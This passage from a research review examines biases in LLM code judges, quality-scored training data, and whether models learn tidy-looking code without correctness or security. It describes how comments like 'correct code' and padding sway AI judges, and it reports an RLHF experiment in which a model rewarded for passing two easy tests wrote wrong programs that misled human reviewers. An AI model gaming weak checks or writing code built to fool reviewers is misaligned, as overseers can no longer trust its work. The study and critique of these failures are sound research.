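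Unused code had a similar effect once there was enough of it. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect. Adding eight lengthened the average solution from about 350 characters to nearly 2,000 and raised the share of wrong Python solutions that Gemini accepted from 36.5 to 53 per cent. The extra functions came from correct answers to other problems, so most of what the judge read was correct code unrelated to the task.

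As a remedy, the researchers also prompted Gemini to write test cases first and judge the code against them. The "correct code" comment then lowered accuracy on wrong Python solutions by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, and most of the other shifts shrank or stayed about the same. But on unedited code, Gemini's average accuracy over correct and wrong solutions fell from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent. It rejected many more correct solutions, perhaps because some of its own tests were wrong.

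### Newer judges

All six of those judges are now obsolete, and their successors are much better at spotting errors in short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs with written requirements. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0 per cent of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7 per cent of the correct ones.

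The second figure was 10.6 per cent before Farrag investigated the programs that the models had rejected. Dozens of programs that the benchmarks listed as correct had real defects, and at least one model had identified the defect in 29 of 39 newly confirmed cases. Farrag was repeating a study by Jin and Chen in which earlier models rejected 41.9 per cent of the programs labelled correct. Faulty labels accounted for part of that 41.9 per cent, because the released code for one benchmark never ran the benchmark's tests.

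These programs were easier to judge than Moon and colleagues' contest entries in at least one respect. Most are small functions with a planted bug, and the functions come from public benchmarks that the models may have been trained on. Farrag also didn't vary the programs' appearance, so the study shows that current judges are far more accurate, but not that they are unaffected by names and comments. More accurate judges should be less biased, since *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found that irrelevant cues usually had their largest effects on hard cases.

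Zhao and colleagues left the code unchanged and put the cues in the prompt. The prompt gave the judge one right answer and one wrong answer, with a short note about each. On program repairs, describing the first answer as a "refined revision" raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 74.4 to 84.0 per cent when that answer was right, and lowered it from 79.8 to 67.5 per cent when it was wrong. A GPT judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent when a note described the right answer as having rich formatting and engaging trivia.

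An appealing description can also count against an answer. Qwen3-4B became less likely to choose an answer when a note described it as extended and highly detailed, whereas unused code had made Gemini more lenient. The direction of a bias evidently depends on the judge and the wording, so a developer cannot assume that every scorer favours long code. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect, which is some evidence that a bare claim of correctness influences judges less than it used to.

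Current models do much worse when they cannot check a claim within a few lines. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell sound code review comments from plausible but wrong ones, which can require looking up names and tracing code elsewhere in the project. GLM-5.3, the strongest model before any special training, identified only 20.8 per cent of the wrong comments. Security is also difficult. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model had to detect security patches designed to deceive it, and was right 55.4 per cent of the time on average.

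A GitHub file is often more like these harder cases than like a benchmark function. It depends on other files that the grader doesn't see, and nobody has written down exactly what it should do.

### From biased judges to biased training data

Moon and colleagues' results do not transfer directly to training data, because their judges had a task description and had to decide whether the code met it. A scorer for training data has only the file, and its developers tell it to reward comments and good names, so they mostly intended appearance to affect the scores. The rubrics are therefore better evidence than the judge experiments that high-scoring files will look tidy. The experiments mainly show that asking about correctness instead would not have removed the influence of appearance, at least with the models of that time.

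Those older judges still matter because datasets stay in use longer than models. JD.com's 2026 pipeline relied on a grader from 2024. A small scorer trained on another model's ratings also reproduces that model's preferences.

A biased judge can still be a useful filter. In the earlier example of 1,000 solutions, selecting the lint-clean ones raised the correct share from 70 to 73.7 per cent. A judge with GPT-4o's accuracy on unedited Python would raise it to 84 per cent. Even if every wrong solution carried the comment "correct code" and no correct one did, the judge would still raise the share to 80 per cent. Real files seldom contain such a comment, so biases towards common features such as length and naming matter most for training.

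Their effect in a single round of selection is moderate. At Gemini's acceptance rates, and with the same mix of correct and wrong solutions, adding eight unused functions to a solution would make it about 18 per cent more likely to be kept. Padded code would become somewhat more common in the training data, and the padded solutions that were kept would be wrong slightly more often than the plain ones.

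The threshold also matters. *Seed-Coder* dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of files, which mostly requires the scorer to recognise very poor ones, so a bias toward docstrings does little harm. The risk is greater when developers keep only high-scoring code that a model has rewritten. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, a model rewrote code into a form closer to documentation, and the developers kept the results that scored above 7. If the scorer favours documentation, the rewriting raises the grade whether or not the code works, which would be a causal Goodhart failure.

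Despite these concerns, models do seem to improve when developers train them on scored code. *Seed-Coder* plots benchmark results during training for two datasets, one filtered only by minimal rules and the other also filtered by model scores, and presents the plot as early evidence that scoring works. Because the first dataset had almost no quality filtering, the comparison cannot show that model scores are better than a set of rules as elaborate as OpenCoder's.

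*Olmo 3* graded files with Stack-Edu's classifiers, then sampled at random from the top fifth of the score range in each language, giving some scores more weight than others. In small training runs, this led to better code benchmark results than using the unfiltered mix of Stack-Edu files or only the highest-scoring files. The second comparison fits the earlier argument for gentle selection, possibly because the files at the very top of the scale are a narrow range of tutorials.

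Stack-Edu's scale gives higher scores to files that resemble school exercises, and the usual benchmarks consist of short exercises. Benchmark scores could rise because the model sees more code of that kind, even if the code is no more correct than before. Filtering by stars also changes the mix of tasks, but Stack-Edu's filter shifts it towards the kind of tasks in the benchmarks.

In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared a model's grades with a direct measure of usefulness. They trained a 1-billion-parameter code model, then trained it further on 20,000 unseen files, one at a time. After a single training step on each file, they measured how much better or worse the model predicted reference solutions to programming benchmarks. This measure has some validity, since further training on the half it rated more useful generally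 gave better benchmark results than training on the other half.

GPT-4o also graded the files' educational value from 1 to 5, giving up to 90 per cent of them a 1 or a 2. Between grades 1 and 4, files with higher grades tended on average to be less useful to this model, though the pattern varied between tasks.

This result matters for graded filtering, but it is narrow. The sample had equal numbers of files in ten languages, including Markdown and assembly, so the grades may partly reflect differences between languages rather than code quality. A single training step also cannot show the benefit of training on thousands of similar files. The study's other findings suggest a reason for the mismatch. Files that helped with HumanEval tended to hurt on DS-1000, a set of data science problems, and the files that helped most changed during training. A single permanent grade for each file cannot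 account for either difference.

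## Whether models learn the look of good code without its correctness or security

The mismatch between GPT-4o's grades and usefulness fits the common complaint that easy-to-collect quality signals teach a model to write code that looks good but works no better. The complaint is plausible, but much of the evidence for it has other explanations. For instance, a filter may have removed variety along with untidy code, or a benchmark may have had too few problems to detect a gain.

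### Four conditions

An experiment demonstrates this failure if it meets four conditions:

1. The model's code improves in appearance, for example with fewer style warnings or more docstrings.
2. Its correctness or security does not improve.
3. There is a matched baseline, meaning the same model without the signal, tested on the same tasks.
4. The signal caused the difference, and not something that changed along with it, such as the amount or variety of the data.

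The second condition covers a mild failure, in which correctness stays the same, and a severe one, in which it falls. Even the mild failure can mislead reviewers who have learned that careful programmers write neat code, because they may wrongly trust a model's neat code for the same reason.

It is hard to show that a model's correctness has stayed the same. If a model solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, its score has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way. In the earlier count of 1,000 files, selecting the lint-clean ones raised correctness by 3.7 points. A real gain of that size could easily go undetected on HumanEval.

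Four of the training experiments from earlier sections compare as follows:

| Experiment | Better appearance? | Correctness failed to improve? | Matched baseline? | Signal the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-star filter | Unknown | Yes, it fell | Yes | Uncertain, since the mix of tasks changed too |
| Training on PEP 8 scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, though the test format also hurt the labelled model |
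| Removing functions with Semgrep warnings | Yes | Yes, though security warnings fell | Yes | Yes |
| Rewriting to a style guide | Yes | No, HumanEval scores rose | Yes | Uncertain, since the rewriting changed much else |

The PEP 8 and Semgrep experiments come closest to meeting all four conditions, but both used small models. Researchers can use prompts to test larger models, because prompts let them change the signal without changing the model.

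### Small changes to a Copilot prompt

The best-known test of this kind, from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021), is now dated. The researchers gave an early version of GitHub Copilot an unfinished Python web application and had it write a function that removes an email address from a database. Such a function can be vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that the database then runs as a command. They made 16 separate edits to the prompt and used CodeQL to count the vulnerable suggestions.

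| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names the lead author of a very popular Python library as the author | 4 of 25 |
| Names the paper's own lead author as the author | 11 of 24 |
| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Misspelt words in comments and function names | 13 of 23 |
| No comment describing the function | 13 of 25 |
| The same comment in different words | 10 of 25 |
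| "In a secure manner" added to the comment | 10 of 25 |
| A note about a fixed SQL injection flaw | 12 of 25 |
| A secure database function above | 0 of 18 |
| A vulnerable database function above | 17 of 18 |

Adding the famous author's name removed only two vulnerable suggestions out of 25, which is weak evidence that Copilot associated reputation with security. Rewording the comment had a larger effect, adding four. The original prompt may also have done unusually well by chance, since 24 per cent of its suggestions were vulnerable, compared with an average of 37 per cent for the 14 edits that did not add a database function. Misspellings still look harmful next to that average, but with so many comparisons, one or two large differences are likely to be due to chance.

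The neighbouring functions had an effect far too large to be chance. They contained a safe or unsafe way to build a database query, which Copilot could copy directly. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that Copilot imitated the security of similar code, but only weak evidence that it responded to signs of a good programmer. The experiment did not test whether the suggestions worked.

### Asking for clean, correct or secure code

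Users often tell a model to act as an expert or to follow good practice. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CodePromptEval, a set of 221 Python functions from real projects. Each function had 32 prompts, one for every combination of five additions: a persona, an instruction to reason step by step, two examples of inputs and outputs, the function's first line, and a list of available packages. The persona was a developer who follows best practices for maintainability, avoids code smells and writes simple, clean code.

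The persona had no statistically significant effect on correctness in GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Mistral, but it led to fewer code smells. The function's first line and the input-output examples improved correctness, though the examples did not help Mistral significantly, and both came with more code smells. With examples alone, 71 per cent of GPT-4o's functions had no docstring, compared with 22 per cent with the persona, step-by-step reasoning and the package list.

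This comes close to meeting the four conditions, because the model and tasks were the same and only the prompt changed. One weakness is that Khojah and colleagues looked for code smells only in functions that passed their tests, so a prompt that helps a model solve harder problems adds longer, messier functions to the comparison. The researchers think the differences are too large for this to explain them entirely.

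The persona result is also less damning than it sounds, because the model produced maintainable code, as the prompt specified. It would be a failure only for a user who expected "best coding practices" to also mean fewer wrong answers.

Prompting for correctness seemed to help StarCoder. Its developers preceded each problem with a file name suggesting a solution and a comment announcing the correct implementation of the exercise, and the HumanEval score rose from about 34 to 41 per cent. The comment may have led the model to imitate more competent programmers, or it may only have indicated that a finished solution should follow, since many exercise files on GitHub leave the answers blank.

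Asking for secure code has become much more effective since the first Copilot. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described only what the software should do, and hidden tests checked whether it worked and whether a known attack succeeded. Four agents repeated the tasks with one extra sentence in the instructions, which asked for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

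| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder | Change in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

For three of the four models, the reminder produced far more secure code with almost no loss of function, so these models could evidently write safer code than they did by default. The models still failed most tasks, and the reminder did little for flaws such as revealing private data, where the programmer has to decide what to withhold. The tasks came from vulnerabilities chosen partly for their difficulty, so the rates are a poor measure of how often everyday code is insecure.

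### Labels for security itself

Training can build in a similar request. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which steers a model with learned prefixes, each a short series of numbers placed before the prompt. One prefix steers the model toward secure code and another toward unsafe code. The prefixes work much like control tokens, and the model's own weights stay fixed.

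He and Vechev trained the prefixes on a small, carefully checked set of security fixes. They used the code that each fix changed to teach the difference between safe and unsafe code, and the code it left alone to keep the model's other behaviour the same. The versions before and after a fix do the same job, usually in the same style, so topic, popularity and tidiness can hardly explain the security label. Under the reweighting formula, such a label can strongly favour secure code within a single task, which a star count cannot do.

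He and Vechev report strong control over security, with functional correctness close to that of the original model. If so, the problem with stars and lint is what they measure, since labeling training code for the right property can change that property in the code a model generates.

Later work has weakened this contrast. SVEN's security rate is the share of distinct programs that compile and are secure. *DeepGuard* (2026), which presents a method for generating secure code, points out that this measure can count a trivial or wrong program as a success. For example, a login function that rejects everybody is hard to break into but doesn't work. Suppose a model writes ten distinct programs that all compile, of which six work, seven are secure and three are both. Its security rate is 70 per cent, but only 30 per cent of its programs both work and are secure.

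*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) uses a score called sec-pass@k, which applies the pass@k formula but counts a program as a pass only if it both works and is secure.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) retested SVEN and its successor SafeCoder with several analysers and functional tests together. CodeQL alone had rated 66.3 per cent of SVEN's programs secure, but only 7.0 per cent passed every check. For SafeCoder, the figures were 54.6 and 10.2 per cent. Between 37 and 60 per cent of the methods' outputs did not work, and the analysers were especially likely to classify those outputs as secure.

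The drop from 66.3 to 7.0 per cent comes from stricter measurement, so it does not show that SVEN made its model worse. Showing that would require a comparison with the joint score of the same model without the prefix. The retest's conclusion that methods of this kind compromise functionality does contradict the original claim. SVEN remains a good example of how to construct a label, but it is no longer reliable proof that security can rise without any loss of function.

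### Correctness, tidiness and security across models

If the appearance, correctness and security of a model's code all reflected one underlying ability, the models that did best on one should usually do best on the others. Comparisons between models can show how closely the three are correlated, but they cannot meet the third and fourth conditions because the models differ in size, data and training.

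Correctness and tidiness are only loosely connected. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, ran Pylint, SonarQube and a complexity checker on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench. Programs that passed their tests had fewer SonarQube maintainability issues on average than those that failed. But the more accurate models tended to write longer, more complex code with more Pylint style warnings.

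Some of those extra warnings are due to longer programs. Qwen3-235B's correct solutions averaged 5.19 Pylint findings on easy problems and 13.87 on hard ones, but findings per 100 lines fell from 45.68 to 33.78. Length doesn't fully explain the differences between models, though. Among solutions that passed the tests for hard problems, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B had 127 findings per 100 lines and Mistral-Large had 32.

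The benchmark also affects the result. On HumanEval, where Huang and colleagues tested 29 of the models, the more accurate ones usually had fewer warnings. Someone who looked only at LiveCodeBench might conclude the opposite, that more accurate models tend to write less clean code.

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) also found more issues in the code of a model that passed more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest pass rate, 77.04 per cent, with 2.11 SonarQube issues per passing task. OpenCoder-8B had the lowest pass rate, 60.43 per cent, and the fewest issues per passing task, 1.45. OpenCoder-8B probably passed mainly the easier tasks, which need less code and leave less room for issues, so the comparison does not show that Claude wrote worse code for the same task.

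Security has improved along with function but still lags behind it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families on 119 tasks in five languages, using both functional tests and attacks. In every family, the newest main model wrote more working, secure code than the oldest. But the share of the newest models' code that worked still exceeded the share that was also secure, by between 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

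A stable gap between how often code works and how often it is also secure can hide progress. Google's models went from 69 to 94 per cent working code, while the gap stayed near 30 points. The insecure share of working code therefore fell from about 44 to 30 per cent. A developer who accepts only working code is less likely to accept insecure code from the newer model.

Progress was also uneven. Almost every model failed to remove line breaks from text before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge entries. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini in most of the weakest categories. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that was more exposed than their predecessors' to inputs that exhaust a computer's resources. Their code treated a user's search text as a pattern with special symbols, while the older models' code used a plain text search. The newer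 code is more flexible and probably looks more sophisticated, but an attacker can exploit that flexibility.

The security company Veracode reports much less progress. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average security pass rate of 56 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in its first report. According to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026), the tests covered more than 100 models, which now almost always produce code that compiles. The average can stay flat while the leading families improve, if weak models keep joining the sample. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared successive models within each family on the same tasks, so their result is better evidence of change over time.

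Wu and colleagues tested agents on harder tasks. Most agents completed about 90 per cent of them, but none produced working, secure code for more than 25.1 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the fewest tasks, 73.6 per cent, but produced slightly more working, secure solutions than Kimi-K3, which completed about 90 per cent. A functional score is therefore a poor substitute for a security test. Neither of these security studies measured tidiness, so the gap between functional and security results is not evidence that the agents had learned to make insecure code look good.

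### The case for a general trait of competence

There is a reasonable argument that weak signals should work better than their direct connection with correctness suggests. If programmers who format their code carefully also tend to program carefully, a tidy prompt or a "good style" label could shift a model's output towards the kind of code they write, improving its correctness and security as well as its appearance.

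An invented example shows how large the benefit might be. Suppose that half of all programmers are careful. Their code is correct 90 per cent of the time and tidy 80 per cent of the time. For the others, the figures are 50 and 40 per cent, and within each group tidiness and correctness are unrelated. With no clue about the author, a model's code would be correct 70 per cent of the time and tidy 60 per cent of the time. Asking for tidy code raises the careful programmers' share of the output from one half to two thirds:

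(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

Correctness then rises to 76.7 per cent and tidiness to 100 per cent. Although the general trait is real in this example, appearance still improves six times as much as correctness. The two sides of the debate are therefore closer than they seem, because a user could get somewhat better code that still looks better than it is.

The strongest evidence for the argument is the experiment in which Codex wrote worse solutions after seeing subtly buggy solutions to other problems, whose bugs it could not simply copy. This shows that a model can respond to signs of incompetence. But the experiment varied only the correctness of the examples, so it doesn't show that layout is a strong enough sign to have the same effect.

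The results are weaker where researchers changed only appearance. Copilot did worse with misspellings, as the argument predicts, but the sample was small. The best-practice persona did not significantly change correctness. When Pearce and colleagues changed the database prompt to load its password safely, 8 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable, slightly more than before. This went against their suspicion, from another of their tests, that good practice in one place encourages it elsewhere. Training on PEP 8 scores also brought no gain, though the model was very small.

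Wu and colleagues argue more narrowly that current agents secure code "as a side effect of writing it well". The table gives the share of attempts, pooled over six agents, that were both working and secure.

| Type of weakness | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% |
| File paths | 24.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Requests to internal servers | 2.4% |
| Exposure of private information | 0.7% |

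General competence would help a model much more with memory safety than with access control. Memory safety depends largely on checks that good programmers write even when they aren't thinking about attackers, such as checking that a position lies within a list. Whether a web page should show a customer's address depends on who is allowed to see it, which may not be clear from the code.

The agents also differed in which tasks they secured. Of the 450 tasks, 198 were secured by at least one agent, but only 19 were secured by all six. The agents seem to differ more in what they know about security than in how careful they are overall, although six attempts at a hard task would differ somewhat by chance.

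Improvement in newer models doesn't resolve the question, because developers may have trained for function and security separately. A direct test would train one large model with a label on tidy code, then run functional tests and attacks on its output with and without the label. Until someone does this, a small benefit from general competence remains plausible, but a large one has little support.

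### Training for quick approval

Optimisation has produced clearer failures. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people approve of. One experiment used DeepSeek-Coder-7B on APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

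The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. They chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward agreed with a reviewer's judgement (correlation 0.59) almost as well as two reviewers agreed with each other (0.63).

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They did not know which model had written each program.

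| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that reviewers accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, the share of its programs that reviewers approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. Reviewers spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Nine of the ten reviewers made more mistakes than before, though with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

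After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made errors harder to find by reading. They also contained fewer obvious mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and they passed the simple tests that reviewers tended to write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set and often failed the reviewer's first test.

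The experiment therefore meets the first condition only if "looking good" means passing a quick check. It meets the second, and the model before training serves as the baseline. For the fourth, Wen and colleagues also trained a model to pass all the tests. Correctness improved, and reviewers accepted fewer wrong programs than from the model trained on two tests. The weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused most of the problem.

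A critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the setup. In a separate experiment on answering questions about stories, the software had cut off most of the text the model needed. With this fixed and other changes made, including a switch to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

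The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and solutions could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics did not repeat this experiment, so its result still stands, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The model trained on all the tests presumably had the same limits. If so, the limits cannot explain why it misled reviewers less.

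Keeping only the programs that passed the same two tests would have helped, because every correct program passes them and only wrong ones would be discarded. If 35 per cent of a model's programs for a problem were correct and 60 per cent passed both tests, 35/60, or 58 per cent, of the programs kept would be correct. An ideal model trained on this pass-or-fail reward could do just as well. The actual model apparently learned to handle simple inputs without getting much better at solving the problems.

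### Which Goodhart failures have appeared

The conditioning results clearly show only one kind of failure, regressional failure, in which selecting on a measure favours its noise along with its target. The PEP 8 and Semgrep experiments and the best-practice persona all changed the signal much more than correctness. Most of the results are consistent with either a very small gain in correctness or none. The lower HumanEval scores after PEP 8 training are an exception, because a noisy signal alone should not make code worse. Learning better layout may have weakened some of the small models' other abilities.

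There is little evidence of extremal failure under conditioning. Files that were more than 80 per cent comments were poor, and Olmo 3's developers got worse results from using only the highest-scoring files than from a broader selection. Neither result shows a model's code looking better while becoming less correct. The damage is much easier to see under optimisation. Rewarding DiffuCoder for any code that Python could parse sharply lowered its HumanEval score, and Wen and colleagues' model shifted towards wrong programs that simple tests could not catch.

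Causal failure can happen without optimisation if someone edits code to improve the signal. Models trained on files that developers had rewritten to follow a style guide learned to change required function names, so they failed MBPP tests. Selecting files that already followed the guide might have had a similar but weaker effect, but nobody has tested that separately.

Adversarial failure remains a risk, but it has not been demonstrated in a trained code model. People buy stars for malicious repositories, and comments can sway a model that judges code, but no experiment covered here follows such a file through a quality filter and into a model's output. Wen and colleagues' result resembles an adversarial failure because the model's code fooled the reviewers. However, the experiment detected no separate aim in the model, and a reward based on two easy tests is enough to explain what it learned.
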